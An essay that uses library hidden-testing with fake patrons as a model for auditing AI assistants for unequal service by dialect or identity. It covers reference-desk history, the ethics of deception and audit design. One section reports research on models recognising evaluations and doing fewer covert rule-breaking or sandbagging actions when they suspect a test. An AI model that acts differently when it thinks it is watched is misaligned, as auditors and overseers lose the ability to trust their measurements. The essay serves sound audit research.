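# Hidden testing with fake library patrons as a model for auditing AI assistants for unequal service

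## What library proxy testing is, and what it means to test an AI assistant the same way

Library proxy testing measures how well librarians answer questions from the public. A researcher trains someone, called a proxy patron, to pose as an ordinary library user and sends them to the library with a prepared question. The researcher then compares the librarian's answer with one checked beforehand. Librarians call the method unobtrusive testing because the staff do not know that a given question is a test. A plainer name is hidden testing.

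Researchers began using proxy testing in libraries in the late 1960s to find out how often librarians answered questions correctly. Some later used it to find out whether librarians gave certain groups worse service than others. That comparison between groups makes the method interesting to people who audit AI assistants, the conversational products that now answer the public's questions on shopping sites, in tax software and in schools.

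### What happens at a reference desk

Reference service is the help that library staff give to people who are looking for information. In 1891 William Child of Columbia's library defined it as "doing anything and everything in his power to facilitate access" to the library's resources. James Rettig quoted Child in a conference volume, Allen's *Evaluation of Public Services and Public Services Personnel* (1991), and thought the definition still sound, but noted that people can read "anything and everything" as they like. A narrower 2008 definition, reprinted in *What's in a Name?*, describes a reference transaction as a consultation in which staff recommend, interpret, evaluate and use information resources for someone with a particular need. The Reference and User Services Association, the division of the American Library Association that maintains the definition, widened it beyond single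 transactions in *Definitions of Reference* (2021), but proxy testing evaluates individual transactions.

People often ask for something other than what they need, so a good librarian asks questions before fetching anything. Librarians call this the reference interview. In *An Evaluation of Reference Desk Service in the Brigham Young University Library*, Hall (1987) worked with four colleagues on test questions that would show whether this interview took place. In one, a patron says that a teacher recommended looking up codeine in the "PDR", a standard directory of prescription drugs, and asks where to find it. If the desk assistant asks what the patron wants to know, the patron asks whether codeine is habit-forming. The patron mentions taking Tylenol with codeine, the real reason for worry, only if the assistant asks a further question. An assistant who simply points to the shelf doesn't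 find out what the patron needs.

Hall's team wrote fifteen of these "escalator questions". Five began by asking for information on a broad topic, and the desk staff asked a follow-up question all five times. The other ten began by asking where a certain book or section was, and staff asked a follow-up question in only five of the ten. Hall suspected that staff either miss the need behind such a request or hesitate to question people who sound sure of themselves. The sample is tiny, but if the pattern holds, two people with the same need can get different service because they open the conversation differently, which is a matter of equality as well as skill.

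### Where the method came from

In 1966 Eugene Webb and three co-authors published *Unobtrusive Measures*, a book on how social scientists can study people without changing what they do. It addresses reactivity, a change in behaviour caused by knowing about a test. Some of its examples came from library records, which researchers can study without meeting the people involved. In one, researchers had judged how much hospital doctors told their patients by counting the books that circulated on the patients' illnesses.

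Terence Crowley applied the idea to library reference desks in 1967. He wanted to know whether librarians gave correct information on current events, which loan records don't measure, so he had people pose as real clients and ask. Thomas Childers followed with a similar study, and their two doctoral dissertations were published together in 1971 as *Information Service in Public Libraries: Two Studies*. Anonymous questioners put standard questions to public libraries, and the two men compared the answers with each library's budget for books and staff. The correct-answer rate was 36 percent in Crowley's study and 54 percent in Childers's. Crowley's questions on current events lowered his rate because librarians could answer them only from up-to-date sources.

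Twenty years later, *Scouting the perimeters of unobtrusive study of reference* (Childers, 1991) reviewed more than sixty such studies. Most of the early ones were done by telephone, which made the library a "black box" because researchers couldn't see how staff arrived at an answer. The results shocked librarians, who wanted to know the reasons for them. Researchers then sent proxies in person to watch which books the staff opened, how many questions they asked back and whether they were friendly. The method spread from public libraries to universities, collections of government documents, law schools and medical libraries. Most studies found that staff gave acceptable answers 50 to 60 percent of the time, which gave rise to a "55 percent rule." *Accurate Answers to Reference Queries May Be Provided Less Frequently Than Expected* (Tewell, 2010) traces the history of that rule and the dispute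 over it. Outright wrong answers were fairly rare, and staff more often turned the question away without trying to answer it.

Childers advocated the method and had proposed it in *Managing the Quality of Reference/Information Service* as a form of quality control, both within a single library and for setting national standards. But his history, printed in Allen's volume, acknowledges that researchers had hoped hidden tests would explain why a desk performed badly and how to fix it, and that after two decades this hope was "still largely unfulfilled". Hidden tests of AI assistants will probably have the same limitation, since the method is much better at finding faults than at explaining them.

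### One test from start to finish

The codeine question came from a test in March 1987. Brigham Young University had replaced the professional librarians at its five reference desks with student assistants, and the library wanted to know how the students were doing. Hall's committee assembled 75 questions, some from real patrons and the rest modelled on those, and looked up the answers in advance. Some questions required a single fact, such as the value of Avogadro's number, while others required the student to know how to search.

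Fifteen library employees served as proxies, and each received five questions, one for each desk. Two years later, for *Evaluating Reference Service in a Large Academic Library*, Elzy, Nourie and colleagues instead recruited twenty undergraduates at Illinois State University and paid them $75 each. They trained the students in groups and then individually, and helped each prepare a cover story in case a librarian asked a lot of questions.

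The Brigham Young script leaves a proxy little freedom. For the codeine question, she opens with the line about her teacher and gives further details only when the assistant's questions call for them. She never suggests a source, and she accepts a wrong answer without arguing. If the assistant points to a shelf, she goes there, looks around long enough to avoid suspicion, and leaves. These rules are meant to make fifteen different people act like roughly the same patron. If one proxy dropped hints while another kept quiet, the results would partly reflect differences between the proxies.

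She fills in a report form out of sight of the desk, recording the day and time, whether the assistant was free or busy, and what the assistant asked to understand the request. She also writes down the answer, the source, any referral to someone else and the minutes spent. At the bottom, she rates how approachable, helpful, knowledgeable and competent the assistant seemed.

In the last step, scoring, the committee compared each form with the prepared answer. For an escalator question, it gave credit only if the student had found out what the patron really needed. Of the 75 questions, the students answered 24 completely and correctly and properly referred another three, for a total of 36 percent. They answered 19 in part and 12 wrongly, and 17 patrons left with no answer. Hall presented these figures as indications for managers and did not expect them to hold for other libraries.

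A correct-answer rate means little without its scoring rule. At Illinois State, proxies put 190 questions to nineteen librarians. Elzy and colleagues gave 15 points for a complete and correct answer, fewer for leading or pointing the student to the right source, and zero for a wrong answer. Only 58 of the 190 questions, or about 31 percent, earned the full 15 points. Including the students whom a librarian sent to a source containing the answer raises the count to 111, or 58 percent.

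### Accuracy and equal treatment

A library cannot tell from any of these figures whether it treats people equally. If it gives everybody the right answer 36 percent of the time, it treats them equally, even though its service is poor. A library that is right 60 percent of the time overall may be equally accurate for everyone, or it may be right 80 percent of the time for half its patrons and 40 percent for the other half.

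At the end of the Illinois State study, some of the students felt that the better they dressed, the better the service they received. It was a sharp observation, and the study could not settle it. Different students had asked different librarians different questions, and nobody had varied the clothes on purpose. To find out, the researchers would have needed matched tests: the same request sent under two or more identities, with everything else held constant. Whatever tells the server who is asking is an identity cue. Clothes are one, and so are a name, a dialect, a stated background or an account history. The result of a set of matched tests is a service gap, the difference in quality of service between groups who made the same request:

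service gap = average quality for group A − average quality for group B

"Quality" here can be the correct-answer rate or any other score that an auditor applies to both groups in the same way. A few library researchers made such comparisons, some by dressing their proxies to suggest different subcultures and others by changing the name on an e-mail.

Librarians have a professional reason to care about both measurements. The Code of Ethics in the American Library Association's *B.1 Core Values, Ethics, and Core Competencies (Old Number 40)* commits them to providing "equitable access; and accurate, unbiased, and courteous responses to all requests". An accuracy study helps check whether responses are accurate, and a matched test helps check whether they are unbiased. The Ohio Library Council's training course *Serving All Patrons Equally* applies the commitment to specific patrons, so that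 a city official gets no preference over others and a homeless person gets no less respect.

### What an AI assistant is, and how it can serve people unequally

An AI assistant is a product that combines a language model with instructions, memory, search tools and filters. The language model is a program that developers train on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Users rarely deal with the model alone. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) describes how a company builds a chatbot from a language model by adding written instructions for the task, training the model further on examples, and screening the conversation with moderation software.

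Each addition can change who gets good service. A shop may instruct its assistant to discuss only the shop's goods, and the assistant may then mistake an unfamiliar phrasing for an off-topic request and decline to help. A filter may block a harmless message. Harvey and colleagues point out that developers who clean training data disproportionately flag text by or about minorities as harmful. A filter with the same fault in a live product would block some users' requests more often than others'. Additions can also help, as when a search tool supplies a fact that the model lacks. An auditor therefore cannot infer the product's behaviour from a test of the model. Researchers had already shown that several language models respond worse to some dialects, but Harvey and colleagues still considered it unclear whether and how the bias carries over to chatbots.

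They therefore distinguish a model audit, which examines the language model itself, from an application audit, which examines the finished system. Proxy testing of an AI assistant is an application audit. Testers only need to be able to ask the assistant questions, as in the telephone tests of libraries, and don't need access to the company's code.

The harm to look for is unequal quality of service, meaning that a system works less well for some people than for others. Suppose two shoppers want to know whether the lid of a cooking pot can go in the dishwasher. One types "Is the lid dishwasher safe?" and gets a yes. The other types "The lid dishwasher safe?", leaving out the verb as speakers of African American English often do, and gets a list of other pots. The second shopper has received worse service, even though a search of the assistant's replies for offensive language would find nothing.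 Harvey and colleagues audited Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, and found that it gave lower-quality responses to requests in minoritized dialects of English, and that typing errors widened the gap.

### What corresponds to what

In a test of an AI assistant, the counterpart of a proxy patron is a test user, an invented user played by a person or a program. Most other parts of a library test also have counterparts, though each match is imperfect.

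| Library test | Audit of an AI assistant | Where the match breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Librarian | AI assistant | One assistant serves millions of people |
| Reference desk | Website, app or telephone line | The company can change what lies behind it without notice |
| Proxy patron | Test user | The assistant may remember the user |
| Question with a known answer | Request with a known answer | The answer varies by chance |
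| Report form | Saved conversation and score sheet | The record is word for word, with no face or tone of voice to rate |

An assistant can answer a request well and a minute later answer it badly, because a language model calculates how likely each possible next word is and most products then pick among the likely ones with some randomness. Librarians have off moments too, but Elzy and colleagues avoided asking any librarian the same question twice, so they could not tell an off moment from a lasting weakness. An auditor can send an assistant the same request hundreds of times. The auditor must also repeat requests, because the difference between a good answer to one test user and a bad answer to another may be due to chance.

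At Illinois State, the researchers spread the students across floors and days so that no librarian would start to recognise them. An assistant with memory can link requests made from the same account, even if different people type them, so an earlier test may alter the answer to a later one. A run of odd requests may also prompt evaluation awareness, which is an AI model's recognition or suspicion that someone is testing it.

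So many student assistants at Brigham Young left within two years that Hall feared the library would "always be starting over" with its training. Library staff change one person at a time, but a company can replace the model behind an AI assistant overnight for every user, so any audit result is tied to the dates of the tests. A patron whom one librarian serves badly can also come back during a colleague's shift, while a user whose dialect an assistant handles poorly will get the same assistant the next day, as will everyone else who writes that way.

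## Deciding whether the testing must be hidden, and whether the deception is fair

A proxy patron lies to a librarian about who is asking and why. People who defend the lie mostly argue that an honest method wouldn't produce the same information. That defense fails if an auditor could learn as much by announcing the test, so it is hard to judge whether the deception is fair without also asking whether the test must be hidden.

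### How much better people do when they know

For about fifteen years, library researchers assumed that staff would do better on a test they knew about. Weech and Goldhor (1982) tested this assumption in *Obtrusive versus Unobtrusive Evaluation of Reference Service in Five Illinois Public Libraries*. ("Obtrusive" is the library term for a test that staff know about.) They put identical questions from a set of 30 to the libraries both openly and in secret, and staff answered a larger share correctly when they knew they were being tested. The difference was statistically significant at the .05 level, meaning that if knowing had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference that large less than one time in twenty.

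The difference was small, though. Childers, in Allen's volume, calls it "significant, albeit not large", and Beth Woodard (1989), in *The Effectiveness of an Information Desk Staffed by Graduate Students and Nonprofessionals*, calls it slight. Childers also describes the five as the best public libraries in Illinois. They may have had little room to improve, so the gain could be larger elsewhere, but a pilot study of five libraries isn't enough to establish that.

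A later pair of studies, reported in *Success in answering reference questions* (1987), had a different result. Frances Benham and Ronald Powell tested reference librarians who knew about the test, which let them collect information about each participant that a hidden test usually can't provide. The librarians scored around 55 percent, in the same range as those in the hidden telephone studies. This comparison is looser than Weech and Goldhor's because the open and hidden tests used different librarians and questions. But it makes sense that awareness would do little for accuracy, since knowing about a test doesn't teach a librarian which directory holds an answer.

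Patience and courtesy are easier to improve at will, and so is equal treatment. Suppose an auditor measures a service gap between groups A and B in secret and then repeats the measurement openly. The two results are related like this:

gap in the open test = gap in the hidden test + (gain for group A − gain for group B)

A group's gain is the rise in the quality of service it receives when staff know about the test. Suppose staff in a hidden test give good service to 70 percent of group A and 55 percent of group B, a gap of 15 points. If awareness adds 3 points for both groups, the gap stays at 15 and the auditor did not need to hide the test. If staff guess that the study is about fairness and take special care with group B, awareness might add 3 points for A and 13 for B, which would shrink the gap in the open test to 5 points. Weech and Goldhor measured the average gain, which could be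 tiny even if the two groups' gains differed greatly.

An auditor who wants to compare groups therefore has a better reason to hide the testing than one who wants to measure accuracy. *"Mystery patient" research* quotes Michelle Meyer, a lawyer and bioethicist, who calls fake patients the only effective way to produce evidence of discrimination in health care. That is too strong, since complaints and records are also evidence, but they rarely show how the same request from someone else would have been handled.

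### The librarians who objected

Wayne Bivens-Tatum was working a Sunday-night chat shift at Princeton's library when a library-school student, posing as a patron, asked him made-up questions for a course. He angrily wrote a series of blog posts about it. In *Alternatives to Deception* (2008), he extended his complaint from that student to hidden testing in general. He called it fraud and thought that a research article of uncertain use could not justify it. He allowed that deception might be barely tolerable if the purpose were vitally important and nothing else would achieve it. He accepted the same test of necessity as the method's defenders, but held that library research fails it.

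He also objected that hidden studies waste librarians' time, and said that non-librarians had conducted every one he had read. At a conference in Denver where he debated fake questions, someone asked whether he thought every reference question mattered. He said no, because he believed that a librarian's job is to meet real needs for information, and that a person with a real need should not have to wait behind someone with an invented one.

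*Still They Persist* describes a second incident, a year after the first. Bivens-Tatum recognised the fake patron from the opening question, which he found improbable. He answered politely and referred the student to their own library. When he asked whether the student was taking a reference course, the student eventually admitted it. A friend had suggested that he just didn't like secret shoppers, and he replied that the shopping might be okay if it were in fact secret.

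That reply is useful to anyone planning an audit. The student had deceived a librarian, or tried to, and had learned only how the librarian treats a suspected impostor. The test was also flawed because a proxy has to be someone the service is meant to serve. Princeton's reference service is for its own people and for questions about the university or its collections, so sending an outsider elsewhere was correct under its policy.

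In a 2004 article in *The Reference Librarian*, summarised by Bivens-Tatum, Bruce Jensen made a narrower case about online reference, where the software already keeps a transcript of every conversation. He called sending in fake patrons when transcripts are available "an irresponsible misuse of the time of librarians and research assistants". It may also make the service worse for real users. He wanted researchers to study the transcripts instead and share their findings with the librarians concerned. Jensen accepted deception at a physical desk, which leaves no transcript, as necessary for seeing the service from the user's side, but Bivens-Tatum rejected it there too.

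For the physical desk, Bivens-Tatum pointed to a 2004 article by Susan Moysa, whose academic library had evaluated its staff without fake patrons. The library took its criteria from the American Library Association's guidelines on how reference staff should behave, then combined self-assessment with open observation. Moysa knew that people act differently when they are observed, but she concluded from earlier research that much of the effect wears off if the observation goes on long enough, and that staff have less to object to if they help design the evaluation from the start.

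### What the alternatives can't do

A single study takes little of a librarian's time. At Illinois State, each librarian faced ten test questions, which at five minutes apiece comes to less than an hour. A class exercise is harder to defend, because it happens every term and the library may never see the results.

Libraries can also run the tests themselves. Woodard, a librarian at the University of Illinois, tested an information desk at her own library. Childers describes three neighbouring library systems around Washington, D.C., that tested one another in rotation, each using its own staff as proxies. None of the three had to hire strangers, and each had its own service tested in return for its staff's time.

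Childers reports that librarians had largely come to accept that people who are paid to serve the public give up some privacy while doing so. I would put more weight on how a study handles the names of staff. Woodard had a supervisor code the desk schedules by type of employee, and an assistant match the codes to the report forms, so that neither could connect an answer with a particular person. Several of her hundred proxies had worried about the ethics of the method, but agreed to take part when they heard that other researchers had used it, that the university's review board had approved it and that the staff would stay anonymous. Woodard also chose proxies who did not consider the technique unethical, so their agreement is weak evidence of what people in general would accept.

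Transcripts of real exchanges are the most serious alternative to fake questions, and for many purposes they are better. Pomerantz, Luo and McClure (2006) had the librarians of NCknows, a chat service shared by libraries across North Carolina, critique transcripts from their own service. In California, evaluators sent a random sample of real questions, with the answers that library systems had received, to a national panel of reference experts. The sample included the vague and difficult requests that test-writers avoid. The drawback, Childers notes, is that someone has to assemble the panel, and its members may disagree about what counts as a good answer.

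What transcripts can't do is hold the question constant across groups. When Julie Arnold and Neal Kaske classified chat questions at the University of Maryland, they found that different kinds of user tended to ask different kinds of question. Imagine a service that gets 95 percent of questions about opening hours right and 50 percent of research questions, whoever asks. Four-fifths of group A's questions are about opening hours, and only two-fifths of group B's. The correct-answer rates are then:

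group A: 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 50 = 86 percent

group B: 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 50 = 68 percent

The transcripts show a gap of 18 points although the service treats everyone alike. A different mix of questions could hide a real gap. An analyst can sort the questions into types and compare users within each type, but two "research questions" may still differ a lot in difficulty, and a transcript often contains no reliable sign of who the user was. A matched test avoids both problems.

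Open observation has a similar weakness. An observer sees whoever comes to the desk, and may wait a long time for two patrons from different groups to bring comparable requests. Asking patrons whether they were satisfied is no substitute either, because people who receive a friendly wrong answer often don't know that it is wrong. In a 1987 study by Patsy Hansel that Childers cites, the library answered correctly 75 percent of the time, yet the proxies were satisfied in 90 percent of cases and ready to recommend the library in 97 percent.

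Jensen's argument succeeds against many studies of accuracy but largely fails against a study of equal treatment. Librarians who want to know how good their chat service is should read the transcripts. To find out whether a name or a dialect changes the answer, they will probably have to invent patrons and then decide how much to tell the staff.

### The middle course in medicine

Medical researchers have long sent fake patients to doctors and pharmacists. They call them mystery, simulated or standardised patients. Their reasons resemble the librarians'. Collins, Moles and colleagues (2020) point out in *Ethical considerations for mystery shopper studies of pharmaceutical sales* that medical records lack detail, that people misreport or misremember what they did, and that an observer may change what happens.

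*Incognito standardized patients for studying healthcare stigma* describes the closest parallel to a matched test. Trained actors present a standard case of a disease, and the researchers randomly vary the patient's attributes to compare how clinicians treat different identities. The clinicians don't know when the visits will take place.

In 2011 the US Department of Health and Human Services planned a study in which callers would pose as new patients and try to book a doctor's appointment. *The New York Times* reported the plan, and the four doctors it interviewed were all indignant. One said that officials who cared about access to care could help doctors instead of spying on them. Two days later, the newspaper reported that the government had shelved the study.

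Jed Friedman of the World Bank, in *Sometimes it is ethical to lie to your study subjects* (2011), thought the doctors probably didn't know that their own profession had already endorsed the method. The American Medical Association supports "secret shopper" patients on four conditions. Everyone concerned, especially the clinicians who will be visited, should know that the programme exists. Managers should use the results to improve care, never to punish, and should keep identifying details from third parties. They shouldn't judge clinical performance on this evidence alone. Fake patients must not interfere with the care of real ones, so anyone who needs urgent care comes first.

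Friedman explains the reasoning through the Belmont Report, the 1979 statement of principles behind American research ethics. Its principle of respect for persons requires researchers to let people choose what happens to them, which deception seems to violate. Its principle of beneficence requires them to avoid harm and, where a study justifies some risk, to keep the harm low and the benefit high. Advance consent, in which the doctor agrees that a fake patient will come at some point without learning who or when, largely satisfies both principles.

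Researchers have told clinicians anything from almost everything to nothing. For *Quality of care for tuberculosis and HIV in the private health sector*, South African doctors consented in writing to as many as three unannounced fake patients over six months. For *Community pharmacists' response to complaints of gastroesophageal reflux*, a researcher telephoned pharmacies in the United Arab Emirates a month ahead and obtained verbal consent. Pharmacists who suspected a test visit were to phone the researcher, who could then decide whether to exclude it. I think this is a particularly good idea because it measures how well the disguise works, a check that Bivens-Tatum's student lacked.

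For *Medication Recommendation, Counseling, and Pricing for Nasal Sprays in German Community Pharmacies*, researchers sent each pharmacy a letter saying that visits would take place at some time in 2020, but no pharmacy could opt out. For *The Quality of Counselling for Oral Emergency Contraceptive Pills*, also in Germany, researchers told the pharmacies only after the study was over. The same university's ethics committee approved both studies.

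Asking for consent makes it harder to know how doctors as a whole would perform, as the South African figures show. The researchers approached 385 eligible doctors, and 221, or 57 percent, agreed. If, say, 60 percent of those who agreed treated the fake patient properly, the rate for the whole group could be anywhere from 34 percent, if all the others would have failed, to 77 percent, if all of them would have passed. The doctors who refuse may be busy or may have something to hide, and the researchers can't tell which.

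Telling staff about the testing can also help them identify the testers. Friedman describes a remote clinic whose staff know everybody in the area and would spot a stranger at once. In *Variations in the quality of tuberculosis care in urban India*, two ethics committees let researchers test providers without their consent, partly because providers in Mumbai and Patna met at association meetings during the study, and news of it could have helped them detect the fake patients. The committees also judged that the visits carried no more than minimal risk.

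The conditions for testing people without their consent are fairly settled. *The effect of a mystery shopper scheme on prescribing behavior* takes them from a 2012 ethical analysis by Karin Rhodes and Franklin Miller: the researchers protect confidentiality, the risk to the people tested is minimal, and the research could produce valuable knowledge. Mark Hall, a professor of law and public health quoted in *"Mystery patient" research*, would ask for extra justification once a fake patient enters the examination room, where medicine depends on trust. A call to the front office about prices or appointments doesn't go that far. Most questions to an AI assistant are more like the call, although people also tell assistants things they would otherwise tell a doctor.

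### Whether an AI assistant can tell

Whether an audit of an AI assistant must be hidden depends on two possible reactions. The model might recognise a test and answer differently, and the company might recognise the tester and arrange better service. An auditor has to deal with these separately, because a disguise may work on only the model or only the company.

There is good evidence that models can recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. The score is the probability that the guesser rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and the human comparison group scored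 0.92. Both models and humans did worse on chat, the form most service questions take, than on long tasks in which an AI system acts with tools. Developers have released much more capable models since, so 0.83 is probably too low for a current one.

In some settings, models behave differently when they recognize a test, which is the kind of reactivity that worried Webb and Crowley. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Bronson Schoen and colleagues (2025) gave models opportunities for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. The models' written reasoning often mentioned that this might be an evaluation. The experiments provided causal evidence that this awareness made covert actions less common and that its absence made them more common.

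Those experiments were alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend when it has a chance to do otherwise. They did not measure ordinary service. Needham and colleagues did include real conversations, so their result bears on whether a model could detect an auditor's question about a cooking pot, but they did not measure whether it would then give a better answer. I guess that detecting a test has little effect on answers to simple factual questions because, as with librarians, it doesn't supply a missing fact. The effect may be larger where the assistant can vary its effort or refuse.

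A particular weakness of matched tests is that one version of a request may look like a test while the other looks ordinary. For example, few real users announce their race and religion before asking about bus times, so a request that does so looks like a test for bias. If the model takes extra care only with the version that looks like a test, the measured gap will be too small or even reversed. To check for this before they start, auditors can mix their requests with real ones, ask a model to pick out the tests, and rewrite any that stand out.

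Auditors can also repeat Weech and Goldhor's comparison on the assistant itself, far more cheaply than in five libraries. They send one set of requests from ordinary accounts with an irrelevant sentence added, perhaps about the weather. They send a second set from similar accounts, replacing that sentence with one of the same length saying that this is a quality check. They send a third set, with the weather sentence, from an account that the company knows belongs to an auditor. Comparing the first two sets shows how the model reacts to an announced test, and comparing the first and third shows whether the company's knowing about the audit makes a difference. If all three sets produce the same service gap, auditors can do much of the later work openly.

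### Whether the company would treat auditors better

A company has more ways to favour a known tester than a library. It can add a setting to the tester's account, send the tester's questions to a stronger model, loosen a filter, or correct the answers to the exact questions on the auditor's list. A head librarian who wanted to cheat would have to persuade a whole staff to cooperate, while a company would only have to change its software, which few of its employees might notice.

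Something similar has happened outside AI. In 2017, Mike Isaac of *The New York Times* reported that the ride-hailing company Uber had used a program called Greyball to identify officials who were trying to catch its drivers breaking local rules. The program relied partly on where people opened the app and which credit cards they used. It then showed the officials cars that didn't exist.

A company can treat an auditor better than the public without planning to deceive anyone. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes between pairs of answers. Meta had tuned that version for conversation and labelled it experimental, but it released a different version for people to download. Anyone who thought the ranking applied to the downloadable model was mistaken. An auditor can likewise end up testing something different from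 what the public uses if a company, trying to be helpful, offers a special test account or access to the model without the public version's instructions and filters.

For an audit of equal service, I think the case for hiding the accounts and questions from the company is stronger than the case for hiding the test from the model. The company can still know about the audit. The South African arrangement would carry over quite well. The company would agree to be tested at some point in the next six months, without learning which accounts or requests were involved. It might improve the service for everybody during those months, which wouldn't be a bad outcome, but the auditor should then test again later.

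If an auditor asks ten companies for permission and the four with the worst assistants decline, the published results will make the industry look better than it is. A regulator with the power to do so can follow the German example and notify companies of the testing without letting them opt out. A public body that buys an assistant can write unannounced tests into the contract. Journalists and academics usually can't do either. Whether the terms of use and the law allow them to test without permission is a separate question from whether it would be fair.

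### Who is deceived, and who pays

The librarians objected mostly that hidden testing took up a working person's time and abused that person's trust. Neither objection applies to a language model in the sense they meant. The company is the party that corresponds to the deceived librarian, and its complaint is weaker. The Belmont principle protects persons, and a company that offers a product to the public can expect the public to examine it. Meyer says that doctors' conduct at work is not obviously private, and that point is even easier to make about a product.

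The burden on the service is usually slight too. An audit that sends 200 requests under each of two identities, with 20 repetitions, comes to 8,000 messages. Librarians at a reference desk would need 667 hours to answer that many at five minutes each. Spread over two weeks, the messages average 571 a day, less than 0.06 percent of the traffic of an assistant that handles a million a day. But a small charity or town library that pays for its assistant by the message would notice the bill, so an auditor should ask it first or offer to pay.

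When the assistant hands a conversation to a human agent, the test again involves a person who doesn't know that the customer is invented. The agent may also have real customers waiting and a manager who times each conversation. Every objection that Bivens-Tatum raised then applies again. The simplest rule is for the test user to record that the assistant offered a person, and to leave before one arrives. This loses less information than it might seem to, because how often an assistant gives up and passes someone on is itself a measure of service, and could differ between groups. If a person joins before the test user can leave, the auditor should end the conversation at once and exclude that person's words from the scoring.

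A company's staff may also be involved without appearing in the chat. A message about self-harm or a threat of violence could lead them to review the conversation, or even to contact the emergency services. The medical association's rule about urgent care applies here with little change. An auditor who needs to test such requests should arrange it with the company instead of using the live service.

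Testing can also harm other users in less obvious ways. *Secret shopper studies* advises researchers who test access to health care to keep their scripts short and never to book a real appointment. Test users of an AI assistant should likewise reserve no tables, hold no stock and file no claims. They should also avoid the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, because a company may use the ratings to train later models. The same article tells investigators to think about how they will disclose any unsafe or illegal conduct they find. If an auditor discovers in the first week that an assistant gives dangerous advice about medicines to people who write in a certain dialect, it would be wrong to withhold that until the report is finished.

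### Outsiders who imitate a minority

Besides the company and its staff, the groups whose members are being imitated also have an interest in the deception. Matched tests often need a test user who appears to be Black, an immigrant, or disabled. If the person or program behind that test user doesn't share the identity, members of the group may object that outsiders are putting it on like a costume, especially if nobody asked them.

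The complaint is partly about accuracy. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson, 2025) compared four models with people in studies of 3,200 participants and 16 demographic identities. The models tended to portray a group as outsiders imagine it, and to make its members more alike than they are. The paper is not about audits, but an auditor who asks a model to "write like an immigrant" risks the same faults. A poor answer from the assistant might then be a response to a caricature that no immigrant would have typed.

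Another concern, which better wording doesn't address, is that Deaf users may have had no part in choosing the questions or deciding what counted as bad service. Auditors who report how an assistant treats Deaf users are making a claim about those users' lives.

But the harm that the audit looks for falls on the same people, and it may be impossible to prove without matched requests. Asking members of the group to do all the testing themselves is also unfair, because it takes up their time and may expose them to poor treatment hundreds of times. Woodard's study suggests a way to reduce the pretence. Her proxies included real undergraduates, graduate students, staff and professors, who asked randomly assigned questions but didn't have to fake their status. In an audit of an AI assistant, paid members of a group could write the requests in their own words, or check wording produced by a program,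 and the program could then send the requests repeatedly. These members should be able to reject a test user they find insulting or false, and they should see the results before the public does. This only partly answers the objection, because somebody is still pretending, but the people represented have at least agreed to it.

### A checklist for choosing

In an open test, the company knows which accounts and requests belong to the auditor. In a pre-announced test, it knows only roughly when to expect tests. In a hidden test, it learns of the test only afterwards. The following steps should help an auditor choose among the three.

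1. Write down the finding you need. For an accuracy figure, or an explanation of a known fault, start with an open test. To learn whether identity changes the answer in the live product, plan a pre-announced or hidden one.
2. Look for existing conversations, from the company or from users willing to share theirs. If they show comparable requests from both groups, you may not need to invent anyone.
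3. Run a small comparison between known and ordinary accounts. If you find no difference in quality or in the service gap, prefer openness, and repeat the comparison from time to time.
4. If the company might favour you, ask whether it could identify your accounts during a long notice period. Pre-announce the audit if it could not. Hide it if notice alone would defeat the test, and write down why you think so.
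5. If you ask for consent, publish how many companies refused. Don't present the results as typical of those that did.
6. Find out where human agents or reviewers may become involved. Stop before they do, or get their agreement in advance and keep their names out of the results.
7. Remove any request that could take a booking, a product or emergency help away from a real person.
8. Ask members of each group that you plan to represent whether they accept the imitation and recognise themselves in it. Change or drop the test users that fail.
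9. Have someone outside the project review the plan. *Strategies for Optimal Implementation of Simulated Clients for Measuring Quality of Care* recommends an ethics board for every fake-client study. If a board says that tests of software are outside its remit, find another reviewer, because the human agents are not software.
10. Set a date for telling the company what you did, and decide now which discoveries would make you tell it sooner.

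## Choosing the questions: the dispute over the 55 percent accuracy figure

After deciding how openly to test, an auditor must decide what to ask. Library researchers argued about this for more than twenty years, mostly because of a figure published in 1986. In *Unobtrusive Reference Testing: The 55 Percent Rule*, Peter Hernon and Charles McClure, two professors of library science, wrote that reference librarians correctly answer about 55 percent of the factual and bibliographic questions they receive. A factual question asks for something like a name or a statistic, and a bibliographic question asks for a publication's details or how to get it. Critics replied, among other things, that a tester can get almost any score by choosing the questions.

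### Where the number came from

Hernon and McClure tested 26 libraries, one public and one academic in each city they visited. All 26 belonged to the Federal Depository Program, through which the US government supplied its publications to about 1,400 libraries. As Tewell explains, this let the researchers write fifteen questions that every library could in principle answer from its own collection. At each library, graduate students in library science, posing as patrons, put seven questions to the general reference librarians and eight to the specialists in government documents. They asked questions 390 times in all over four months.

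The librarians answered 241 of the 390 correctly, or 62 percent. The specialists scored 65 percent and the generalists 59. *Unobtrusive Studies and the Quality of Academic Library Reference Services* (Whitlatch, 1989) breaks down the other 149 cases. The librarian gave wrong information in 96 of them, about a quarter of all 390, didn't know and referred the patron to nobody in 30, and wrongly said that the library had no source with the answer in 23. Refusals, which at least let the patron know to try elsewhere, were rarer than wrong answers, the reverse of the overall pattern that Childers described.

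The librarians were also quick. Two-thirds of the correct answers came within three minutes and 89 percent within five, and the time spent hardly varied with the question. Hernon and McClure drew a second rule from this, that librarians spend no more than five minutes on most such questions. The librarians referred patrons to someone else in only 17 percent of cases, which suggests that many stopped early when they could have passed the question on.

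Hernon and McClure's study found 62 percent, but it gave rise to a 55 percent rule because they combined its result with those of earlier hidden studies, both their own and other people's. Tewell puts the range at 50 to 62 percent. The rule is therefore a rough average of averages from studies that used different questions in different kinds of library. It also obscures some awkward results, such as the rate of only 37 percent in McClure and Hernon's own 1983 study of government documents questions.

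If trained professionals couldn't answer more than 60 percent of factual questions, the two men asked, should libraries keep giving reference desks so much staff and money, or should they work harder on accuracy? After that, few people discussed the choice of questions calmly. Most defenders of the rule taught in library schools, while most critics worked in libraries, and the defenders tended to dismiss the objections as excuses for poor work.

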